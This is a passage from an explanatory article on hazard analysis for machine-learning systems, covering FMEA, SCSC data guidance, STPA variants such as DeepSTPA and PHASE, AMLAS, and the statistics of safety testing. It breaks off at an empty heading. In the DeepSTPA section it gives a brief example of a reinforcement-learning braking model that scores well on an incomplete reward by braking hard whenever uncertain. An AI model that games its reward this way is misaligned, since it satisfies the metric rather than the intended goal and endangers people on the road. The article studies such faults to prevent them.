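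Occurrence is hard to score for a different reason. In a factory, it reflects how often a process produces a defective part. If a machine errs once in a thousand operations, one brake in a thousand is defective. But a company writes its labelling instruction once, and if the instruction is wrong, every car in the fleet has the fault. "Occurrence" could then mean the chance that somebody writes a bad instruction, the share of images it affects, or how often a car meets a wheelchair user. These can differ enormously, so a team has to choose one before it scores anything. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues wrote new criteria for all three ratings because the traditional scales were ambiguous when applied to machine learning.

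The detection rating depends on what the team already suspects. If somebody has noticed that the test images were labelled under the same instruction as the training images, the right rating is 10, because the tests cannot reveal the error. The label error then scores 360 and goes to the top of the list. A team that trusts its tests might rate detection at 2, and the same error would score 72.

Practitioners have several ways to avoid relying on the risk priority number. Many teams act on any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that converts the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority, with severity counting most. Schmitt and colleagues cite a later edition of this handbook, but their 2025 worksheet kept a column for the old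 number.

*Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (2023) criticises both the subjective ratings and the accuracy of the risk priority number. It proposes replacing judgement with a model trained on past FMEA records to predict the probability that a component or product will fail. Despite the similar name, this method is unrelated to the ML FMEA, which analyses machine learning rather than using it as a tool. Training the model requires a history of comparable failures, which a company building a new kind of detector is unlikely to have.

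### Assurance levels instead of products

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, deals with the same difficulty by asking how carefully a team should check its data. Its *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026), which dates from 2014, uses "data safety assurance levels", with higher levels requiring more rigorous evidence that the data has the properties the system needs. SCSC explained in version 3.7 (February 2025) that it developed the levels because data may have no failure rate, which makes "likelihood" a troublesome word. A team still judges likelihood, but only as high, medium or low, and then looks up the assurance level in a table.

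| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the car company classed the label error as major with medium likelihood, the error would get level 3. A moderate fault with high likelihood, such as the shadow error, would get level 2. This order is sensible, but the table does not guarantee it, because a team that judged the label error to have low likelihood would give both faults level 2. SCSC lets organisations adapt the table but wants them to review whichever version they use.

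### Losing a property of the data

SCSC's view of hazards is close to the idea of a latent hazard. "Strictly speaking", SCSC says, data "can neither cause nor prevent harm", but the loss of a data property, such as completeness, typically presents a hazard. These statements are compatible because the path to harm is indirect. However, SCSC uses "hazard" for an earlier link in the chain than Green did, who classed mislabelled data as a causal factor.

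Whether a property is lost depends on how the data is used. The nuScenes detection classes are complete enough for comparing research methods, but not for a car that has to brake for wheelchair users. SCSC lists 24 properties and does not regard the list as exhaustive. The table gives the ones most relevant to training data, with an invented example of how each could fail.

| Property | Meaning | Example of its loss |
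|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is correct, true and unaltered | An attacker changes some of the labels |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing or lost | No images show wheelchair users |
| Consistency | The data follows a common view of the world | Two labelling firms draw boxes by different rules |
| Fidelity | The data maps well onto the real thing | A simulator makes murky water look too clear |
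| Timeliness | The data is as up to date as required | The street images predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | Someone can link the data to its source | Nobody knows which firm labelled an image |
| "Goldilocks" | There is neither too much data nor too little | Reviewers can look at only a tiny share of the images |

Labels can be consistent and still systematically wrong, because labellers who follow the same faulty instruction agree with one another. To find such an error, the team has to compare the labels with the actual street, which checks their completeness or fidelity.

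SCSC builds its process on six principles:

1. Define safety requirements for the data that address its contribution to the system's hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that comes from how the system uses its data.
5. Match the confidence in all this to how much the data contributes to the risk.
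6. Maintain the principles through every change, reuse, redeployment and change of purpose.

The fourth principle covers cases where the data itself is fine. SCSC's example is a ship's navigation display that, when zoomed out, drops small chart features the crew needs to know about. The sixth principle is new in version 4.0 and matters a great deal for machine learning, because developers often reuse public datasets for purposes their creators did not intend, and retrain models on new data.

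SCSC recommends looking for risks in two ways. Analysts can start from each function of the system and ask which data properties it relies on, or start from the data and ask what happens when a property fails. SCSC expects both for medium- and high-risk systems, and recommends a review of past accidents for every system. For the second approach, it supplies guide words that a team applies to each property in turn, for instance to ask about a loss or partial loss of integrity. HILLS instead applies its guide words to steps and settings. Starting from properties helps because a team can ask whether the street images are complete even if it has forgotten to list labelling as a step.

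SCSC describes a 2020 study whose facilitator realised that the team, using the guide words in the guidance, had overlooked several failure modes. One was a system overloaded with data, and another was a system that correctly rejects bad data but has to keep doing so for a long time. SCSC now lists the right quantity of data as a separate property, partly because of incidents in real systems. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that lists of prompts grow mainly when people discover what they have missed.

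SCSC's treatment of machine learning is still developing, and it lists further work on the subject among its planned improvements. In the 2025 edition, SCSC made training data one of more than twenty categories of safety-related data and warned that recorded data may lack critical edge cases. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026), the practical companion to the requirements in Volume 1, points out that bias, poisoning and omission can affect even data curated specifically for training. It has two chapters on AI and machine learning, and others on missing data and rare events.

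### Hazard lists for data sets and models

In 2023, Carter and colleagues proposed doing a hazard analysis on machine-learning data sets. For the street images, analysts could work out what the car would do if the data lacked each type of object in turn. Omitting parked bicycles may look the same as omitting wheelchair users in a count of labels, but the consequences on the road are very different.

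A team can also start from an existing catalogue. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 "AI hazards" collected from the literature, including incorrect labels, insufficient representation in the data, poor design choices, and training on the test set. It defines an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system failing to do what its developers intended. This definition covers most latent hazards, but also problems that begin after deployment, such as a gradual change in the inputs.

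Schnitzer and colleagues judge each hazard against its own criterion instead of multiplying ratings, so a common but minor hazard cannot lower the priority of a rare but deadly one. A team first removes the hazards that are irrelevant to its project and explains why in writing. For each remaining technical hazard, it chooses a measurement and a limit, such as the largest acceptable drop in performance when the input is noisy, and keeps working until the model meets the limit or the team concludes that it cannot. Some hazards, such as a poor choice of model, come from people's decisions and are hard to measure, so a second person reviews the developer's written justification. Fixes can still conflict, since training a model to tolerate noise may reduce its overall accuracy, and the team then has to measure both again.

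Schnitzer and colleagues tried the process on a neural network that looks for a type of power-grid fault that can start wildfires. They simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total, working through four of the hazards. They dismissed discrimination between groups of people because the data consisted only of voltages and currents. Changing inputs did matter, because temperature and humidity differ between grids. The trial is better evidence that the process is workable than that it is effective, because the interviewees already knew the project well and may have been aware of these problems beforehand. Schnitzer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it showed the framework's effectiveness.

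A catalogue lists incorrect labels as a possible failure, so a team does not have to think of it themselves. But neither the catalogue nor the ML FMEA worksheet shows which labels are incorrect. Someone still has to know that people in wheelchairs cross roads and notice that the instruction leaves them out.

### What the ISO documents ask for

Several international documents call for analysis of data and training but leave the choice of technique largely to the developer. Schmitt and colleagues reviewed the main documents in 2025. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on road vehicles whose functions may be inadequate even when nothing has broken, calls for developers to identify possible insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in its measurement data. An annex describes the need to analyse the offline training process, which takes place before deployment.

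ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods but gives little guidance on how to do it. Schmitt and colleagues later say the report recommends a process FMEA for offline training, but their own summary supports only a weaker claim.

ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigour and best practice throughout the pipeline. The document was still in development when Schmitt and colleagues wrote their paper, and by June 2025 Torc Robotics was calling it recently published. In their 2026 paper, Schmitt and colleagues matched the ML FMEA's records to the requirements of all three documents, among others. A completed worksheet can therefore help a company show that it has examined each step, but an assessor would still need to check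 whether its ratings and controls are sound.

Makers of medical devices have separate guidance in ISO's *Medical devices*, a supplement on machine learning to the risk-management standard ISO 14971. It covers risks from data management, unwanted bias, training, and testing of the trained model. The supplement does not change the requirements of ISO 14971, so a manufacturer handles a labelling error through the same risk process as any other hazard in the device.

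## Analysing development as a control structure

Analysts using HAZOP or FMEA divide a system or process into parts and consider how each part could go wrong. They can miss a fault in how the parts interact. In the wheelchair case, the people who requested the data, labelled it and tested the detector could all have done their jobs correctly, and the car would still not brake.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for problems of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst asks who or what gives commands, what the commands act on, and what information comes back. Engineers in aviation, defence and nuclear power use it on their machines. A few researchers now apply it to the development of learned components, where managers, data teams and programmers give the commands.

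### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not due to be running at that point. However, the programmers had made it start early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

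Another of their examples did no lasting damage. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

In both cases every component did what its designers had specified. Leveson and Thomas infer that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the way components interact. Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but they cannot assess its safety this way because a part's safety depends on where it is used. The anti-theft device, for example, was harmless everywhere except on a ferry.

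This kind of analysis suits learned components well. A detector that misses wheelchair users because its training labels omitted them is doing what it was trained to do, so investigators looking for a broken part would find none.

Leveson and Thomas group Reason's Swiss cheese model with the domino model because both describe an accident as a chain of failures. This is somewhat unfair to Reason, whose latent conditions include management decisions that were not mistakes. Still, thinking in terms of chains leads to different remedies than thinking in terms of control. An engineer who sees a chain tries to put barriers between events, while one who sees a control problem asks who could have kept the system out of the dangerous state and what that person would have needed to know.

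### Why a wrong label is not a hazard on this view

STPA starts from losses, which can be anything that the people with a stake in the system value, from a life to a reputation. A hazard is then a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas set three criteria:

1. A hazard is a state or condition of the system, and "not component-level causes or environmental states".
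2. It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, though it need not do so every time.
3. It is a state that the designers want to prevent.

"Aircraft in flight" fails the third criterion, since an aircraft has to fly to be useful. "Aircraft too close together" passes all three. "Brake failure" fails the first because it refers to a component. Leveson and Thomas give it as an example of a common mistake, confusing a hazard with its cause.

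By the same reasoning, the hazard in the wheelchair case is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people in the road. A wrong label is one possible cause, as a hydraulic leak would be. The term "latent hazard" is therefore wrong for a fault in the data, because being hidden does not make a fault a hazard. Green likewise classifies mislabelled data as a causal factor.

The rule has a practical purpose because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, analysts who start with component causes easily overlook less obvious ones. A team that starts with "wrong label" will look for wrong labels, whereas a team that starts with "the car does not keep a safe distance from people" may also think of a driver who has stopped watching the road. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, which would be impossible if every fault in the data had its own entry. A short list can still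 cover many accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper in the same tradition, holds that a thorough analysis of hazards can prevent whole classes of accidents, even though engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system.

### How STPA works

After listing the losses and hazards, the analyst rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people in the road." The analyst spends the rest of the analysis looking for ways the system could violate these constraints.

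The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that makes decisions and gives commands. Its commands go down the diagram to whatever it controls, and feedback comes back up. Every controller has rules for choosing commands (its control algorithm) and beliefs about what it controls (its process model, or mental model for a person). In the car company, a data manager controls the labellers through the instruction, and their questions are part of the feedback. If the labelling firm does not pass questions on, the diagram has an arrow going down but none coming up. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose such a flaw.

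In the third step, the analyst checks the commands for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways. The aircraft examples in the table come from Leveson and Thomas, and the labelling examples are invented.

| How a command can be unsafe | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | Instruction to labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The system does not brake after landing | The company sends images of wheelchair users with no rule that covers them |
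| Giving it causes the hazard | The system brakes during a normal takeoff | The instruction describes only people on foot, though the images include wheelchair users |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system starts to brake too late after touchdown | The company corrects the instruction after the labellers have finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | The company keeps using the instruction after it starts selling the car in a city full of electric scooters |

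The context matters because no engineer would include a command that was always unsafe. An instruction that covers only people on foot would be harmless if all the images came from a staircase. A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. That completeness covers the ways a given command can be unsafe, but it does not guarantee that the diagram includes every command. A team that leaves labelling out of the diagram will miss the faulty instruction, just as it could with the original ML FMEA, which had no labelling step.

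The last step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and each explanation is called a loss scenario. The data manager may have believed that labellers would mark anybody in the road, whatever the instruction described, and no feedback corrected the belief. The analyst also considers cases in which the command was right but was not received as issued, for instance because the labelling firm gave its staff an old version. Each scenario suggests a requirement. For the first, labellers need a way to report people whom the instruction does not cover, and somebody has to answer those reports before training begins.

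STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably prevent the harm. The labelling instruction therefore stays in the analysis even though the car has radar, whereas HILLS would let a team stop before it reached the labels. STPA also does not assume that the specified functions are correct, which helps with the wheelchair case, where everyone followed the specification.

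### A braking system trained by trial and error

Most analysts who apply STPA to learned components have modelled only the system in operation. In 2023, Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for work that combined STPA, or the accident model behind it, with machine learning or autonomous systems. They found 144 papers and narrowed them down to 31. All 31 modelled the system in operation, and only two also modelled its development. Those two dealt with autonomous vehicles and covered attacks as well as accidents.

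STPA does not rule out analysing development. Leveson and Thomas count development processes among the means of controlling safety, alongside others such as maintenance and government regulation. Analysts seem to have left development out from habit. Qi and colleagues argue that for ordinary hardware and software, information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root cause. Analysts therefore had little reason to draw more than the control structure for operation.

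DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the model. It was demonstrated on an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward score. Because the model learns from a simulated environment instead of a set of labelled examples, the first stage of development is preparing that environment.

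The developers appear in the diagram as controllers. They design the reward function and the driving scenarios, which go to the training stage. There they also choose the structure of the network and how much the model should experiment instead of repeating what has worked before. They plan the tests for the trained model, run them in simulation or in a real environment, and put the model in the car.

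Qi and colleagues list two unsafe control actions by the developers: an incomplete reward function and a wrong hyperparameter. If the reward leaves out a goal, the trained model can send the wrong signals to the brakes. For example, if the reward penalises only hitting things in front of the car, the model can score well by braking hard whenever it is uncertain, and the vehicle behind may run into the car.

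An ordinary STPA of the car would already include the last failure in this chain, that the braking component does not give the right signal. DeepSTPA lets the analyst trace that failure back from the car through testing and training to the reward function. Each arrow leads to a decision somebody made. The analyst can also look for faults inside the model. One listed fault is an image-processing layer whose window is so large that it extracts too little information.

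However, the published entries fall short of the handbook's standard. "Wrong hyperparameter setting" has no context or hazard and gives a developer nothing to check. Qi and colleagues list three mishaps (damage to the vehicle, damage to its surroundings and human injury) but no hazards in between. The oversized window is a cause of a bad command, not a command. These faults are easy to repair. To give the developer something to correct, one could write that the developer provides a reward function with no penalty for needless braking when the car will drive in traffic, so the car does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind.

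In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) also analyse reinforcement learning, but they begin with the trained model. They divide its task into phases, test each phase under disturbances such as wind, and use the failures to change the reward and the training. Their simulated delivery drone got past a tree every time in still air, in 95% of attempts in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second. They concluded that the training had included too little wind and that the reward had not enforced a minimum distance from obstacles. They then added more wind to the training and a minimum distance to the reward, but have not yet reported whether the drone improved.

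They judged the original drone safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of hazards, which included coming closer to the tree than the permitted minimum. The drone had done that even in still air.

### A sepsis warning for premature babies

The fullest application to development is PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed in *From Silos to Systems* by trying out STPA on three projects. The projects are a sepsis warning for premature babies in a Dutch hospital, a Canadian insulin pump that learns each patient's dose, and storyboard artists' use of image generators. For each project, they drew three system boundaries and made a control diagram for each boundary. They have since revised the guideline, most recently in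 2026.

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that begins after a baby's first week. It is hard to recognise because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests may not confirm it until it is well advanced. The hospital's model, a linear regression, estimates a baby's risk before a doctor suspects anything. It was running in "shadow mode", meaning doctors did not use its output.

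| Boundary | Who or what gives commands | Some of the hazards | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | The training set is mislabelled, unbalanced or too small | 9 |
| Model development and evaluation | The data scientist or development team | The model performs poorly, or nobody evaluates it adequately | 12 |
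| Clinical use | The doctor and, in some set-ups, the warning system | The doctor misunderstands the output or diagnoses sepsis too late | 12 |

The unsafe control actions in the first row include putting babies in the wrong group (sepsis or no sepsis) and choosing the wrong clinical measurements. A subtler one is including information in the training set that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if the records show that somebody ordered a blood culture, the model may learn to rely on the order. It would then look accurate on old records but be of little use as an early warning, because it would detect sepsis only after a doctor had suspected it. Checking the records for mistakes would not reveal this fault, because it can occur even when the data are free of errors.

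Rismani and colleagues traced the problems with the data to four general scenarios. In one, the data team had not asked doctors what data to collect or how to process it. Their diagram for this stage leaves doctors out, so this scenario must have come more from the analysts' knowledge of the project than from following the arrows in it.

Clinical use has two diagrams because the warning system's role depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore an alarm, it is feedback, and the doctor is at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to use the system, the alarm is in effect a command. In both cases, the model could show acceptable accuracy when tested alone, but a doctor who misreads or overtrusts the alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis.

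#### Missing feedback and retrained models

In all three projects, Rismani and colleagues found that feedback was missing between the teams responsible for different parts of development. Model developers often use a data set that another group collected earlier, and they have no way to send feedback to that group. If they notice something odd in the labels, they may work around it in their own copy, and the next team to use the data gets the same labels.

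The storyboard project shows another form of this. One team sets the requirements for filtering the training images, and another builds the filters. If the first team is overloaded with reviews and delivers its requirements late, the second may use old or default filters. The diagram also has no feedback from the data scientist to the analyst who sets the safety requirements, so the analyst cannot tell whether the data meets them. Rismani and colleagues suggest that somebody may need to approve the quality of the data before anyone uses it. Inspecting the filters might reveal a bad setting, but it would not explain why the setting was bad or prevent the same problem with the next data set.

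They also describe losses caused by changes in a model's capabilities. After retraining, an update or a new use, the model may no longer match the safeguards and habits that people built around the old one. A doctor who has learned over several months that the sepsis alarm is rarely false may keep trusting it after a retrained version starts raising false alarms.

Rismani and colleagues call this class of scenario unique to AI and say traditional STPA does not typically consider it. This is an overstatement, because Leveson and Thomas already tell analysts to look for control algorithms that become inadequate over time and for false beliefs about what a system can do. Learned components differ in how quickly these problems can arise. Engineers can replace a model overnight, and everyone who works with it then has an outdated idea of how it behaves. PHASE's advice to update the analysis as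 the system changes is sound whether or not the problem is new.

### When a mislabelled data set becomes a hazard

A hazard is defined as a state of a system, and the analyst decides what the system includes. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson calls this choice arbitrary and recommends drawing the boundary around the conditions that the designers have some control over. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of toxic gas, but they cannot control the wind or stop people from moving nearby. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment. A local government can decide where people may build, so its boundary and hazards would be different.

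PHASE applies the same principle to development. In the sepsis project, one boundary encloses data collection and processing, which form a system for producing a training set. The supplement to the current version lists a mislabelled training set as the third of five system-level hazards at this boundary and links it to loss of life or injury. At the boundary around clinical use, the hazards include late diagnosis, and the mislabelled data would be one of its causes.

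Mislabelled data in the training set meets Leveson and Thomas's three criteria for a hazard. It is a state of the system under analysis, because that system produces the training set. It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the environment now includes the developers who train the model and the doctors who use it. It is also a state to prevent, since the job does not require mislabelled data.

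A wrong label is therefore a cause in an analysis of the car and can be a hazard in an analysis of the labelling, even when both analysts agree on all the facts. Much of the dispute over the term "latent hazard" comes from this difference in which system is analysed. HILLS analyses one large system and adds the word "latent" to show that the harm has to pass through the rest of it, while PHASE analyses a smaller system and omits the word.

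The analysis of the insulin project comes closest to the idea of a latent hazard, although the term does not appear in it. Within the boundary around the dosing model's design, the hazard is that the model gives too large or too small a dose in the simulator. Rismani and colleagues link this hazard to loss of life because, although a simulated overdose cannot hurt anyone, the same model could later control a real pump.

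The choice of boundary also affects who has to act. Each hazard becomes a constraint, so a data team whose hazard is a mislabelled training set has its own constraint to meet. In an analysis of the whole car, mislabelling is one cause among many, and the finding may never reach the person who writes the labelling instructions. Leveson's own scheme can achieve the same result, but only if someone remembers to pass a requirement from the car's analysts down to the data team.

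There is still disagreement over where to start the analysis. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door that opens whenever somebody asks. This is a good design for a building, where people may have to escape from a fire, but on a moving train it could kill a passenger. Nobody could discover this by studying the door alone, so Leveson concludes that analysts have to work down from the larger system to the component.

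The same applies to labels, so a data team that limits its analysis to its own work still needs to know what the data is for. PHASE allows for this by starting each analysis with the losses, which in the sepsis project include the death of a baby. However, the sepsis tables link each hazard directly to the losses and omit the steps between: a mislabelled record, a model that underestimates the risk, an alarm that does not sound, and late treatment.

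Omitting these steps makes mistakes harder to notice. The table links loss of life to a mislabelled training set but not to one that is too small. A model trained on too few babies could also miss a case of sepsis, and writing out the steps for both problems would show that either could lead to loss of life.

### Cost and the analyst's choices

The main objections to STPA are that it demands a lot of time and skill and that its results depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) estimates that it takes about 40 hours of hands-on training to become proficient. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as even slower and more difficult than ordinary STPA.

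Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has proved much less costly than the traditional methods, but they give no figures. For the storyboard project, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, or 30 to 36 hours in total. That is a small effort compared with relabelling a large data set. Collecting the information took more effort. The storyboard project involved eight interviews and a workshop of 15 people, and the insulin pump project involved monthly meetings over eight months. Analysts inside a company would already know many of the people involved, so collecting the information should take them less effort.

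Another drawback is the length of the output. The storyboard analysis produced 47 unsafe control actions and the sepsis analysis 33, each with one or more scenarios. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This avoids the doubtful occurrence scores of FMEA, but it does little to rank the findings in a medical project. Of the 13 hazards in the sepsis tables, 11 are linked to loss of life or injury.

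The objection about boundaries is stronger. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the results can be "drastically different depending on the chosen scope of analysis", and that analysts who are free to include social factors may also leave them out. An analyst who draws the boundary around the trained model will miss the labelling instruction, however careful the rest of the analysis is.

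One answer is that every method requires a similar choice. A HAZOP team decides what counts as a part, and an FMEA team decides what counts as a step. In STPA the choice is at least visible in the diagram, where a reviewer can point out a missing person or arrow. The rule that boundaries should enclose what people can control also narrows the options. It favours including development, because developers can change a label or a reward function far more easily than what a trained model has learned.

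Rismani and colleagues also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. This is good advice, but in their own projects one person led all the analyses and the others mainly contributed expertise or reviewed the results. In the sepsis project, they left nurses and parents out of the diagram of clinical use to keep it simple, a choice that a nurse on the team would probably have objected to.

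## Testing the finished model instead of auditing its history

An analyst who uses guide words, scores or control diagrams examines how people built a component. A tester can instead run the finished detector on street images and count the pedestrians it misses. Pedestrians mainly need the car to brake for them, however good or bad the labelling instruction was.

### The case for judging the product

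Many deviations in development make no difference to the result. If some labellers draw their boxes a little too large, or an engineer picks a learning rate that is slightly too high, training may still produce a detector that finds everybody it should. In a process review, somebody still has to list, discuss and score both deviations. Testing the finished detector reveals only the errors it makes, whatever their cause.

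A faultless history does not guarantee a safe model either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. An auditor reviewing how the 50 models were developed would have judged them all the same, but while they were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, their accuracy differed widely on degraded ones.

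The preference for measurement is older than modern machine learning. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers who only follow a standard when they could measure a program's reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepted that measurement is not always practical. Testing is sometimes the only option. For example, a carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier may never see the labelling instruction.

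Engineers can prove some properties of software mathematically instead of testing for them. But *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) finds that for learned components, such proofs cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks. Nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as a formal property of pixels. The report concludes that verification is "forced to rely on testing".

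### From a hazard to a test

A tester first needs to know what to test for. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, derives this from the hazards of the whole system. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing the model's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it.

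One of their examples concerns a self-driving car approaching a crossing. The system's safety analysis requires the detection component to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. Nobody can check this directly on a model that outputs boxes on an image, so the engineers translate it into requirements they can test on that output. For example, each box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Another might require the model to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and throughout a defined range of lighting.

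The figure can be well below 1 because the rest of the system may compensate. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose detector is 80% accurate on each image, but which looks at several successive images and uses the majority result. This works for errors that vary from image to image. However, a detector that has learned to ignore wheelchairs may miss the same person in every image, in which case the majority result is also wrong.

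The model's requirements lead to requirements for its data, which fall under four headings.

| Heading | What it covers | Example from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data matches the conditions of use | The camera is positioned as it will be on the vehicle |
| Completeness | Whether the data covers the ways those conditions vary | Images come from all times of day, in sun, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
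| Accuracy | Whether the data and its labels are correct | Labellers record each pedestrian's position as the point nearest the roadway |
| Balance | How the samples are distributed | Data for a model of kidney failure should not come almost entirely from men, as 93.6% of one such dataset did |

Complete coverage is rarely possible. With 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are already 16,856 combinations. AMLAS asks the team to find out which are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

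The team then assembles three datasets. Developers train the model on one and check it on another, but they never see the third, the verification data. If they saw an image the model failed on, they could adjust the model until it passed on that image without fixing the wider weakness. Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. For more critical models, they may need to belong to a separate team or organisation.

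AMLAS combines test results with evidence about how the model was developed. Its central claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and verification supplies the direct evidence. Hawkins and colleagues add two arguments to this claim, one about how the team managed its data and one about how it trained the model, both supported by logs of the decisions made. The process generates 34 pieces of evidence in all, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system. This combination is sensible because test data also has a history, and a mistake in how it was requested, collected or labelled can make the test result worthless.

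### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a detector has the same probability *p* of missing a pedestrian in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no misses cannot conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out values of *p* that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. The usual limit is 5%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is the solution of

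(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials, and the tester needs more if even one fails.

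The trials also have to represent actual use and be independent. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames but perhaps only 50 pedestrians. A detector that misses somebody in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the tester has closer to 50 independent trials than 36,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives cautious bounds for test results that may depend on one another.

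Testing takes impractically long for systems with the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

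Driving enough miles to test an autonomous car's safety is just about feasible. In 2016, the research organisation RAND asked whether test driving could show that autonomous cars are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is the same 3/*n* calculation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

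However, those miles included a fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Figures for human drivers include such deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. One death raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance from 275 million to roughly 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The calculation also assumes a fixed failure rate, but the rate can change whenever a company retrains its models.

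Generalisation bounds offer another route to a number. These are theorems of the form

true error ≤ measured error + margin

which hold with a chosen probability. The margin depends on the training data and on how complex the model is. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed feeding such a bound into the hazard analysis of the whole system and training on more data until the bound was low enough. They admitted that the best bounds for deep networks were still wrong by orders of magnitude, although they ranked models in roughly the right order. The theorems also assume that the data in use comes from the same distribution as the training data. Adding hand-picked difficult cases, as Kaindl and Kramer recommended, can break that assumption. A simple count on fresh test images is usually more informative.

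Both routes measure errors against the labels. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may fail on at most 0.2% of signs. To show this with 99.99% confidence, the detector must fail on fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images. The calculation is sound, but it requires a representative test set "with perfect quality".

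### Misses that nobody counts

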